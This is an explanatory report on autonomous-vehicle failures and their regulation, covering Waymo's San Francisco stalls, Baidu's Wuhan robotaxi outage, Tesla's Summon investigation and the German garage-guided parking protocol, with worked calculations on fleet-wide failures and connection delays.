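Six months later, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again. More than 100,000 people had come to the city for the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). After fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end. KQED reported that more than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

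This time, crowds and a closed bridge had filled the few roads out of the park. Dark traffic lights were not the problem, so the night did not test Waymo's blackout update. Some of the cars ran out of battery in the queue and needed a tow truck. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, noted that Waymo had not said how many.

Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for obstructing key roads. It reported that at 9 p.m., 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, twice the share on a busy day the previous October. Human drivers were evidently stuck too, though stalled Waymo cars on a connecting road may have been part of the reason. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things", but he still wants state regulators to consider banning Waymo from city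 streets during major events.

The mobile network is a more likely cause here than in December. Many people in the area lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman said that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once even if the connection works. If the cars did lose their connections, the failure was much like Cruise's in 2023. Waymo has blamed only "extreme traffic congestion".

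More assistants would not have helped cars with flat batteries. Waymo could have prevented those stalls by keeping cars with little charge away from the crowds, or by limiting how many cars it sent into a park with so few exits. Both are decisions about the whole fleet, as was the decision about when to suspend service in December.

Clearing stalled cars does not seem to have become much easier. Some sat idle for so long that they had to be towed. Mayor Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides that let emergency workers move a Waymo car "did not work as designed". If the reports are true, the city was worse off in that respect than during the blackout, when first responders managed to move two cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

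Smith called the night a "red flag", but he doubts that bans during big events can be more than a short-term measure, because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* describes a federal bill on emergency hotlines and training for first responders. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such hotlines within 30 seconds.

In November 2026, a storm flooded some of San Francisco's streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service again. The blackout update could not have helped here either. In all three emergencies, the jams built up as more cars drove into the same trouble, unlike in Wuhan, China, where about a hundred robotaxis stopped at once.

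## The Wuhan outage: a hundred robotaxis stop at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, and stayed there. Some were stuck in the fast lanes of busy roads with passengers inside. Local police blamed a "system failure", but neither the police nor Baidu has explained what failed.

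A traffic officer gave the figure of 100 in a video, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu has not given a number. Its Wuhan fleet was its largest, with over 1,000 cars according to heise online's *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan*, though other reports put it in the hundreds. If there were 1,000, about one in ten stopped. More cars may have stopped, and many of the others were probably parked or charging.

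### Two hours on an elevated road

A passenger surnamed Zhou got into an Apollo Go car at about 8:30 p.m. The car kept warning her of a problem and advising her not to open the door, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. After more than ten minutes, the car stopped on an elevated road. Police began receiving calls about stranded cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

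By then a man surnamed Lu was stuck in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. At about 10:40 p.m. he said he had been there for nearly two hours. Traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 p.m. and got him off the road. Zhou waited an hour and a half before traffic police who were passing by rescued her. Around midnight the police announced that all the passengers were out, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Robotaxi Outage In China Leaves Passengers Stranded On Highways*.

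The car doors worked, so passengers were "trapped" only where it was dangerous to get out, such as on an elevated ring road with nowhere safe to walk. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, an Associated Press report in Courthouse News, describes one passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen read "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes." When nobody came, the passenger opened the door and left.

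Only some passengers reached help quickly. The passenger who walked away had pressed the SOS button and reached a person within seconds. Lu's calls from the screen in the back of his car kept cutting off. A livestreamer who gave his name as Luka told Bloomberg that he needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) adds that he later called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place. Only a handful of passengers have told their stories, and Lu and Luka may be the same man.

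The five-minute promise on the screen was probably meant for a single breakdown. Suppose a company has 20 rescuers and each rescue takes 30 minutes, including the drive. With 100 stranded cars, the first 20 passengers wait half an hour, the last 20 wait two and a half hours, and the average is 90 minutes. Baidu has not published its real staffing, but waits of 90 minutes to two hours roughly match this calculation.

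### Crashes, but no reported injuries

Some drivers ran into the stationary cars. WIRED found evidence of at least three crashes, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*. In one, a driver hit the back of a robotaxi after the car in front of him suddenly changed lanes to avoid it. Carscoops described what seems to be the same crash and reported significant damage to the front of his SUV. A witness told WIRED that a minivan had badly damaged the back of another robotaxi, though the two people standing beside it looked unharmed.

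The driver of the SUV said he had no time to react, which is plausible. If two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, two seconds apart, and the first swerves 20 m from a stationary robotaxi, the second driver first sees the robotaxi from about 69 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking of 6 m/s², he needs about 74 m to stop, so he hits it at about 28 km/h. If he follows only one second behind, he hits it at about 65 km/h.

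The videos are consistent with the police statement that nobody was hurt, because many rear-end crashes damage only the cars. But the police made that statement about three hours after the first calls, and whiplash can take a day to appear. Neither the police nor Baidu has published a count of the crashes.

### Competing accounts of the cause

Police gave a preliminary explanation of "system failure", which could mean a failure in the cars' software, Baidu's servers or the connection between them.

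Apollo Go's customer service blamed "network abnormalities", according to EVMagz (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu's car also played an automated message about a "network issue" after about 30 minutes. If this explanation is right, the cars lost contact with Baidu. The software may stop a car that receives no message from the company's servers for a set time. Industry sources told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the stops were probably a built-in safety response, which would fit this explanation.

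A general breakdown of the mobile network is unlikely, because stranded passengers were phoning customer service and the police from the same roads. Baidu's own connection to that network could still have failed.

By August, Chinese reports were describing a fault in Baidu's cloud, the data centres that serve the whole fleet. One of them, the news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), names no source for this. In a cloud fault, the mobile link works but the servers stop answering or send something wrong, such as a bad map or a mistaken command to stop. Baidu had already suspended its Wuhan service once, in August 2024, because of a fault in shared map data, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

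A car cannot easily tell whether a server has stopped responding or the connection to it has failed, so the network and cloud accounts may describe the same event. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely to have failed than the driving software.

A bug in the cars' own software could also stop many of them together, for instance if a security certificate expired on all of them at once. But Apollo Go operated in many other cities, and the reports describe stops only in Wuhan. This suggests a local cause, such as a regional server or a software version used only there. The evidence is weak, because a few stalled cars in a smaller fleet might have gone unnoticed.

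Baidu's records could probably show whether a timer or a message from the servers stopped the cars. If every car stopped the same number of seconds after its last message, a timer stopped them, but if each stopped immediately after receiving a message, the message was probably at fault.

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city would publish the findings of its investigation. On 24 July, Bloomberg reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and FintecDaily found in September that Baidu still hadn't. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) summarises Baidu's results of 16 November, which credit Apollo Go with an excellent safety record, and does not mention Wuhan. As of early December 2026, no official finding appears to have been published.

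### One fault, a hundred cars

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many cars, or several safeguards, at once. Each robotaxi has its own cameras, computer and brakes, so a broken camera in one car doesn't affect the others. But if every car needs contact with the same server to keep driving, a server fault can stop them all. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that this reliance on centralised cloud systems makes robotaxis especially vulnerable to shutdowns.

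An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 cars are on the road day and night. In any hour, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping because of a fault of its own. If these faults are independent, the chance that all 100 cars stop in the same hour is

0.001¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻³⁰⁰,

which is zero for all practical purposes. Now add a server fault that stops every car and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any hour.

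| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped per hour, on average | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Five or more cars stop in the same hour | About once in 1,600 years | About once in 14 months |
| All 100 cars stop in the same hour | Practically never | About once in 14 months |

The average reliability of a car is a poor guide to the reliability of a fleet, because the shared fault causes practically every mass stop but only one in eleven stops overall. Halving the faults in individual cars would cut stops by 45% but would not protect a company any better against an outage like the one in Wuhan.

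A second server helps if it fails independently of the first. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both fail together in one hour in 100 million. But if engineers install the same faulty update on both, the backup fails too. A vote among recognition models that share one camera has the same weakness.

Engineers can also limit the damage by dividing the fleet into ten groups, each with its own server and update date. Each fault then stops only a tenth of the cars, though faults don't become less common. Baidu may already do something like this, which would be one reason only part of its Wuhan fleet seems to have stopped.

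A lost connection can both stop a car and cut off the remote assistant who might have moved it. During the San Francisco blackout, most of Waymo's cars were probably still connected and waiting for a remote assistant to answer. If the Wuhan cars had lost their connection, Baidu's staff had to reach them by road, through the traffic the cars were holding up.

### Where should a car stop?

An immediate stop can be the right response to a fault in one car, though the best place to stop depends on what has failed. But Chinese media, including the technology outlet 36Kr, argue that dozens of cars stopping together endanger traffic across the city, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*.

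Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, so it is the right choice for a car that can no longer detect its surroundings or steer. But a car that has only lost its connection can still do both. Zhu said that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over, and Tech Brew noted that robotaxis are generally designed to. Nobody has explained why these did not. Baidu's software may have treated the fault as too serious to keep driving, or the cars may have needed a remote instruction to pull over.

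There is some evidence that the cars could still drive. Luka's car moved under a human driver, so its motor, steering and brakes worked. Lu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If the car drove itself off, it had been able to pull over all along and lacked only an instruction. But an Apollo Go driver came to Lu's car with the police, so a person may have moved it.

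On an elevated road, there may be no free space at the side. The car could then continue to the next exit, or even finish the trip, using only its onboard computers and stored map. The main risk is that it meets something it cannot handle without remote help. Even so, either option would have been far better than leaving 100 cars stopped in traffic. Suppose a car needs remote assistance once every ten hours of driving. If 100 cars lose their connection with 20 minutes left in each trip and try to finish, about three will get stuck on the way. If each instead takes an exit two minutes away and parks, the average number stuck falls to 0.3.

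These figures are for cars that have lost only their connection. If a server has sent them a corrupted map, carrying on could lead to a false go, and stopping soon is safer. A disconnected car also can't be told about a closed road or ordered to stop. It makes sense for the car to leave a fast road before parking, but finishing a long trip is harder to justify.

### When pulling over did the harm

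Moving to the kerb can also injure someone, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). She survived with serious injuries.

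Cruise's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the road. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after a similar crash. Pulling over was a reasonable response to a blocked lane, but the software had failed to detect the person under the car.

After a collision that may have involved a person, as in the Cruise case, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked around and under it, but after a lost connection with no collision, as in the Wuhan outage, it should get out of the traffic. The Wuhan crashes combined the two problems. If another vehicle has hit a stranded robotaxi, the robotaxi should not pull over automatically when its connection returns, because someone may be standing or lying beside it.

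### The pause on new permits

In late April 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 cars. Its unnamed sources said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Three government agencies had met officials from the cities concerned and told local governments to carry out safety reviews.

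The government did not confirm the pause, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). The pause did not affect services that already had permits. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said they were operating normally. China had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

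The pause lasted about three months. The national review finished in late June, and by 24 July some cities were issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, for trials in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, cautioned that the restrictions had not been fully lifted. Each city still had to do its own safety assessment, and the new permits covered only tests.

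That limit no longer applied everywhere by October, when the carmaker Xpeng received a permit to carry paying passengers in robotaxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this as the last major test before full commercial approval. The nationwide pause has therefore ended in practice, though some cities may still be withholding permits. A mandatory national safety standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

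Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended rides across Wuhan. Early reports that it had quickly resumed normal service there were wrong, or true only briefly. Residents saw its cars on the roads again in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August service had partly resumed, and passengers could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily reported that users in one of them, Caidian, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

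On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. The notice now lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride.

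## Parking by phone: Tesla's Actually Smart Summon

Actually Smart Summon lets many Tesla owners call their empty car to them across a car park. The owner picks a destination in a phone app and holds down a button, and the car drives there, steering round obstacles. If the owner lets go, the car stops. Tesla launched the feature in the United States in September 2024 with a top speed of 6 mph (about 10 km/h), according to Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026).

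Tesla classes Summon as a Level 2 system, so the owner has to supervise it, much as a driver has to watch for a Tesla missing a red light. But the owner has a touchscreen instead of a brake pedal, and the order to stop has to travel from the phone to the car. The danger is therefore that the car keeps going, whereas in Wuhan a lost connection may have left cars standing in traffic.

### From thumb to brakes

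Tesla has not published the exact route of the stop command, but any system of this kind needs roughly these steps.

| Step | Where time or the connection can be lost |
|---|---|
| The car sends camera video to the phone | The picture is already old when it appears |
| The owner sees a hazard and lifts a thumb | Reaction time, or the owner misses the hazard |
| The app registers the release and sends a message | A slow phone or a frozen app |
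| The message travels to the car | Network delay, or the message never arrives |
| The car's computer applies the brakes | A short processing delay |
| The car slows to a standstill | Braking distance |

An owner who looks directly at the car avoids the video delay, but one who watches the screen faces both delays, as a remote driver does.

At 10 km/h a car covers 2.8 m every second, so each half second of delay adds about 1.4 m. The owner's reaction time and the braking distance come on top. With the values from the red-light examples, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking of 6 m/s², the totals are:

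| Delay | At 10 km/h | At 13 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 m | 6.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.2 m | 8.3 m |
| 1 s | 7.6 m | 10.1 m |
| 2 s | 10.4 m | 13.7 m |

Every distance in the 10 km/h column includes the 4.2 m the car travels while the owner reacts, so an alert owner matters more than a good connection unless the delay is long.

There seems to be no published measurement of Summon's delay. For a rough comparison, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 100 milliseconds from the operator to a test vehicle and 300 milliseconds back, over a real wireless network. A car moving at 10 km/h would travel another 1.1 m during the combined delay. The delay could be considerably longer for a phone with a weak signal in a concrete car park.

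If the connection fails completely, the car never receives the release signal. It has to detect that messages from the phone have stopped arriving and stop by itself. Short gaps are normal on a wireless link, so the car has to wait before it reacts. If it waits two seconds, it travels 5.6 m before it begins to brake. A shorter wait reduces that distance but causes more needless stops. In garage-guided parking, the car stops after losing the connection because its driving permission expires.

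### The limits in the owner's manual

According to the *Summon* chapter of Tesla's US Model S manual, the phone must be within 85 m of the car. Beyond that distance, the car slows to 3 mph (5 km/h). It pauses beyond 100 m and ends the session beyond 105 m. A session also ends after 475 m of driving or seven and a half minutes.

Summon cancels if the phone goes to sleep or loses its connection to the car, but Tesla does not state how quickly. Tesla also warns owners that there may be "a slight delay" between letting go of the button and the car stopping, depending on the quality of the connection. Owners are supposed to allow for this by anticipating obstacles, which is hard because Tesla does not say whether the delay is a tenth of a second or a full second.

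Tesla lists poor mobile coverage among the conditions in which Summon may abort or not work as intended. The mobile network therefore seems to matter even when the owner is standing a few metres away.

Tesla intends Actually Smart Summon only for private car parks and driveways, and disables it on public roads. Tesla requires the owner to have a clear line of sight to the car before starting the feature, but only recommends maintaining it once the car is moving.

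### From 16 reports to 159

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24033, into an estimated 2,585,000 cars on 6 January 2025. The opening document, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), lists 16 crashes. Only four involved Actually Smart Summon, and in those the cars hit posts or parked vehicles. The other 12 involved its predecessor, Smart Summon, which had a shorter range.

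The agency knew of several alleged crashes in which the user had too little time to react, and planned to examine whether connection delays lengthened the stopping distance. Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under the standing federal order on crash reports. That order covers publicly accessible roads, so it may not apply to many car park crashes.

By the time NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. It learned of 142 from Tesla's answers and only 17 from complaints, so complaints alone would have missed about nine in ten. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), no crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow.

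NHTSA put the incidents at "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions, but the true share is probably far below 1%. The 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600 sessions if there were two million sessions, and about one in 63,000 if there were ten million. Tesla gave the agency the exact number of sessions but asked it to keep the number secret. The incident count is probably too low, since an owner who scrapes a bollard has little reason to report it.

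### Posts, snow and a gate arm

Most incidents happened early in a session, when something was close to the car. The cars hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. NHTSA found that the app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they could not always tell when the car was about to hit something, for example when it reversed near a kerb.

Even a good view may not help at such short range. Suppose a car reverses from a standstill at 0.5 m/s² towards a post 1 m behind it, and the owner lets go of the button 1.5 seconds after it starts to move. If the car brakes hard at once, it stops about 40 cm short. If braking starts half a second later, the car reaches the post just as the brakes come on. If the post is only 50 cm away, the car hits it before the owner lets go of the button. The speed at impact is below 4 km/h in both cases, which fits the minor damage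 in the reports.

In two other crashes, the software did not detect that snow was blocking some or all of the forward-facing cameras' view, and the cars drove through snowy car parks into empty parked vehicles. In another incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit and hit it.

The user never told the car to stop in any of these three cases, so they provide no evidence about the speed of the connection. In the snow crashes, the obstruction was visible in the video on the phone, which shows that a person watching the video can miss the same problem as the software.

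### Six updates

Tesla sent out six software updates while the investigation was open. NHTSA has published Tesla's table of them, with dates and reasons.

| Available from | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 (two updates) | Switched off one camera-blockage detector indoors, in tunnels and near closed garage doors, where Tesla preferred its other detectors |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | Stricter checks of the front cameras' view, to catch snow and condensation |
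| 6 February 2025 | A new network for working out which space is occupied, with the clearest gains at moving gates |
| 11 September 2025 | Gate detections from a second network, so that the car responds to gates more reliably |

NHTSA's closing summary gives 20 November 2025 as the date of the last update. Tesla's table lists that as the date the company began installing the update in new cars.

All six changes concern what the car detects. They don't address the phone connection or give the user a fuller view, although NHTSA had identified the incomplete view as part of the problem. Tesla's priority is understandable, because the owner doesn't need to spot a bollard that the car detects. But the manual still lists blind spots near the front wings and warns that the car may not stop for very low objects, so the owner is the only safeguard in those cases.

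NHTSA closed its Smart Summon investigation because incidents were rare and minor, and noted that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that the agency had found Tesla's updates adequate, but NHTSA did not make that finding.

### What happened to the question about delay?

Ten days after opening the case, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025). It lists three parts of the alleged defect: the car's failure to detect or respond to its surroundings; the user's lack of awareness or time to react; and app malfunctions and "delayed or loss of connectivity".

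NHTSA asked Tesla for the system's latency limits, including how much lost connection the system tolerates. It also asked how Tesla had accounted for human reaction time and whether the company had any safety studies of people controlling a car from outside. For each crash, NHTSA requested the time between the user letting go of the button and the impact.

Those times could show whether delay caused any of the crashes. If a user let go when the car was travelling at 10 km/h and was 2.8 m from a post, the car should have stopped in time unless the delay was longer than about three-quarters of a second. If the user let go only at the moment of impact, even an instant connection would not have prevented the crash.

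Tesla answered in three parts, and none of the accompanying letters contains a public latency figure. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) of 28 February covers the number, length and distance of Summon sessions. The request of 28 March covers Tesla's assessment of the alleged defect, and the request of 25 April covers the feature's restrictions, safeguards and data transmission details. Tesla asked for the marked material to be kept secret permanently, arguing that competitors could profit from it and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand.

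Some of this may well be a trade secret, but a competitor probably wouldn't gain much from knowing the maximum delay in milliseconds. Owners could use that number to judge how early they need to let go of the button.

NHTSA's closing summary contains no finding on delay or lost connections, although the agency had included both in its definition of the alleged defect. The agency may have checked Tesla's figures privately and found no cause for concern, or it may have dropped the question once it was clear the crashes were minor. Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the closure, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

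### Was NHTSA right to close the case?

On the evidence it had, the agency was probably right not to order a recall. Ninety-seven scrapes among millions of sessions are a weak reason for one, particularly after Tesla had already changed the software. The agency also has limited staff and was investigating FSD's behaviour at red lights and in poor visibility, where people had been injured or killed.

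The lack of injuries is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a rare, serious injury. If there were two million sessions and no injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 670,000 sessions (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of sessions). A car moving at 10 km/h will usually only dent another car, but it can badly hurt a small child if it runs over them, and small children are hard to see between parked cars.

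Closing the case is therefore easier to defend than leaving the question of delay unanswered. NHTSA could have closed the case and still said publicly whether any crash followed a late stop command.

### Watching from 85 metres

Tesla relies on the owner to catch what the car misses. At the maximum distance of 85 m, a child one metre tall looks as tall as a 7 mm mark held at arm's length, compared with a 10 cm mark at 6 m. The video partly makes up for the distance, but it shows the view from only some of the car's cameras, on a small screen and with a delay.

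Experiments suggest that even short delays impair remote control. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot became measurably slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The experiment was small, and a Summon user has an easier job because the car steers itself and the user only has to stop it.

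Practice helps too. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) followed remote drivers in Las Vegas and found that events such as late braking were most frequent in their first 200 km. A Summon owner would need more than 420 maximum-length sessions to cover that distance, and many owners will have only Tesla's manual to prepare them.

The crash reports can't show how well owners supervise the car overall. When an owner lets go in time, there is no crash to report, and Tesla has not published how often that happens. The three cases in which users did nothing may be a small minority, but they show that the owner is a weak backup for problems that develop slowly on a screen. The early collisions show the same for obstacles right next to the car. The owner is probably most useful in between, when someone walks towards a moving car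 from several metres away.

Other systems and rules keep the user much closer to the car. Kia's *Remote Operation function operation status* gives a range of about 4 m for remote parking with the car key. The Hong Kong Transport Department sets a limit of 6 m and expects the system to end the manoeuvre immediately if the user is farther away. Teslarati reported that Tesla's feature had the same 6 m limit when it arrived in Europe, because of a United Nations rule. Owners complained that the limit made the feature much less useful, which is fair, since someone that close can easily walk to the car.

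The UN limit may soon rise to 15 m, which would still be less than a fifth of Tesla's US range. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplements to the 03 and 04 series of amendments* (2026) records that a UN working party backed the change in September 2026, with a final vote due in March 2027. Industry groups had argued that measuring distance by radio is inaccurate, so carmakers have to stop the car well short of 6 m to be safe. They also said systems with a longer range had been in use for years without any known safety problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts at an earlier meeting recalled that the 6 m limit came from the need for a clear line of sight, and Canada's representative asked for more data and raised the risk of misuse. Japan has asked that the collection of accident data continue.

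### Faster cars after the investigation

In May 2026, about six weeks after NHTSA closed the case, Tesla raised Summon's top speed from 6 to 8 mph (13 km/h) on cars with its newer computer. Electrek attributes the company's confidence to new driving software that reacts faster. The software may help the car avoid obstacles by itself, but it doesn't improve the owner's reactions or the phone connection. At the new top speed, the stopping distance in the earlier example with half a second of delay grows from 6.2 m to 8.3 m, and an impact has 78% more energy.

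In June, Tesla announced the feature for the Cybertruck, its large pickup, though Vlad (2026) noted that the company gave no date. NHTSA's reassuring crash record comes from smaller cars, nearly all driving at 6 mph or less. If injuries appear at the higher speed, the agency can reopen the question, and it already has Tesla's confidential answers about delay.

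## Parking guided by the garage, and what happens when the radio link drops

In garage-guided parking, a computer in the building takes over the job that a Summon owner does with a phone, and it also does most of the driving. The garage has to keep renewing the car's permission to drive, which expires within a second. Tesla keeps its figures on delay and lost connections secret, but the German car industry has published figures for garages that can be used to calculate how far a car travels after the radio link fails.

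### The garage at Stuttgart Airport

The best-known example is the P6 car park at Stuttgart Airport, which the parking company APCOA runs. The engineering company Bosch equipped the building, and Mercedes-Benz builds the cars that can use it. The owner books a space, gets out and sends the car off with a command from a phone. According to Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking*, cameras in the garage detect lanes and obstacles. A photograph in *Driverless parking system approved for commercial use in Germany* (Moran, 2022) shows one of them, a stereo camera that uses two lenses to judge distance.

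Bosch and Mercedes-Benz first showed the technology in 2017, in the garage of the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart. Two years later they obtained a special permit to run selected cars without a safety driver, and at the end of 2020 they brought the system to the airport.

Germany approved the system for commercial use in November 2022. Bosch's *World first* describes it as the first Level 4 parking function to receive this approval, for certain versions of the Mercedes S-Class and EQS. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) reports that the approval covered only this garage. That limit makes sense because much of the driving system is in the building. A car that parks safely in P6 could hit someone in a garage where a pillar blocks a camera's view.

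Bosch and APCOA planned to equip more garages across Germany. It is unclear how many they have equipped, or whether the Stuttgart service is still running in late 2026. The companies do not appear to have published how many trips the cars have made or how often the cars have stopped unexpectedly.

### Car, garage or both

The international standard for automated valet parking is ISO 23374-1, the first part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Automated valet parking systems (AVPS)* (2023). It distinguishes three types of system by whether the car or the garage detects obstacles and plans the car's path. In type 1, the car does both with its own sensors and computer. In type 2, the garage does both and the car carries out its instructions. In type 3, the car and the garage share the work.

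Stuttgart's system relies on sensors in the building, as type 2 systems do. Ceiling cameras can see behind a parked van that would block a car's own view, and the car doesn't need expensive sensors. But every garage needs to be equipped, and the car can't move without a radio link. A type 1 car could, in principle, finish parking without one.

In March 2023, the German car industry association, VDA, published *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, a detailed protocol for type 2. This voluntary recommendation specifies the messages between car and garage, their timing, and what each side must do when something fails. Bosch evidently contributed, since the glossary credits it with many definitions, but the Stuttgart system may not follow the published version in every detail.

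### Before the car may move

A parked car switches off most of its electronics, so the carmaker's server first wakes it over the mobile network. The server also sends the car the garage's network address and the certificates (digital identity documents) it needs. The car then joins the garage's Wi-Fi, or stays on the mobile network if both sides support that, and opens two encrypted connections. On each connection, the car and the garage check each other's certificates.

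One connection resends any lost message, which suits one-off commands such as an order to end the trip. The other carries messages that the garage repeats ten times a second, such as driving permissions, and never resends them because a newer message would arrive before the lost one could be replaced.

Both sides send a heartbeat, a short message that shows the connection still works, once a second on each connection. If the car receives none for five seconds, it closes that connection. A car at 10 km/h covers 13.9 m in that time, so this timeout would be far too long as the only safeguard. The expiring permission stops the car quickly, and the car uses heartbeats mainly to decide when to replace a dead connection.

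Next, the garage has to confirm that the car on its cameras is the car on its radio link. If it confused two waiting cars, it could check that the path was clear for one and then tell the other to drive. The car therefore flashes a code with its indicators, left for 0 and right for 1, with a pause before and after each digit. With VDA's recommended 200 milliseconds per flash or pause, an eight-digit code takes 3.4 seconds and has 256 possible values. A 20-digit code, the longest allowed, takes 8.2 seconds and has about a million. From then on, every safety message has a checksum calculated partly from this code, so a message meant for another car fails the check.

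The garage must also estimate the time on the car's clock, because permissions expire by that clock. It requests the time from the car every 100 milliseconds. If a reply arrives 100 milliseconds after the request and gives the time as 500.0 seconds, the car may have read its clock at any moment in between, so its clock now shows between 500.0 and 500.1. The garage uses 500.0 as its estimate and subtracts a little more as time passes in case the car's clock runs slow. Permissions can then expire slightly early, but not late. If the garage cannot estimate the car's time, it must not send any permissions.

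Finally, the car checks that its doors and windows are closed, that it has enough fuel or charge for 30 minutes or 5 km, and that it is not plugged into a charger. The owner has to confirm that no people or animals are inside. Cabin sensors can check this, but VDA does not require them. Anyone left inside can still open a door unless its child lock is on, and opening a door stops the car.

### Separate channels for driving and for safety

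VDA's protocol separates the messages that tell the car where to go from the ones that decide whether it may move at all.

In the version of the protocol that leaves the most to the car, the garage sends the path in short segments, each a series of points with a maximum speed. It also sends the car's position at least every 100 milliseconds, accurate to 5 cm. The car steers itself along each segment and stops at the end unless a new one has arrived. Segments should be about 6 m long for smooth driving. In two other versions, the garage's computer drives the car remotely, directly controlling how sharply it turns and how fast it speeds up or slows down.

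The safety channel carries the driving permissions, and the garage sends a new one every 100 milliseconds. Each permission sets an expiry time, a direction (forwards or backwards), a maximum speed, and limits on curvature. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so a limit of 0.2 per metre to the left and right rules out turns with a radius under 5 m. The garage only has to make sure that the area the car could reach within these limits is clear.

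The car compares its movement with the latest permission at least once every 20 milliseconds. If it is moving too fast, turning too sharply or going the wrong way, or if the permission has expired, it brakes as hard as it can. The safety channel cannot steer the car or speed it up.

This makes some serious mistakes harmless. If a bug makes the path planner command 10 km/h toward a wall, but the permission allows only 2 km/h there, the car brakes. The planner can be complicated and occasionally wrong, as long as the simpler permissions are right. But both channels may well depend on the same cameras, in which case neither will detect an obstacle that the cameras miss.

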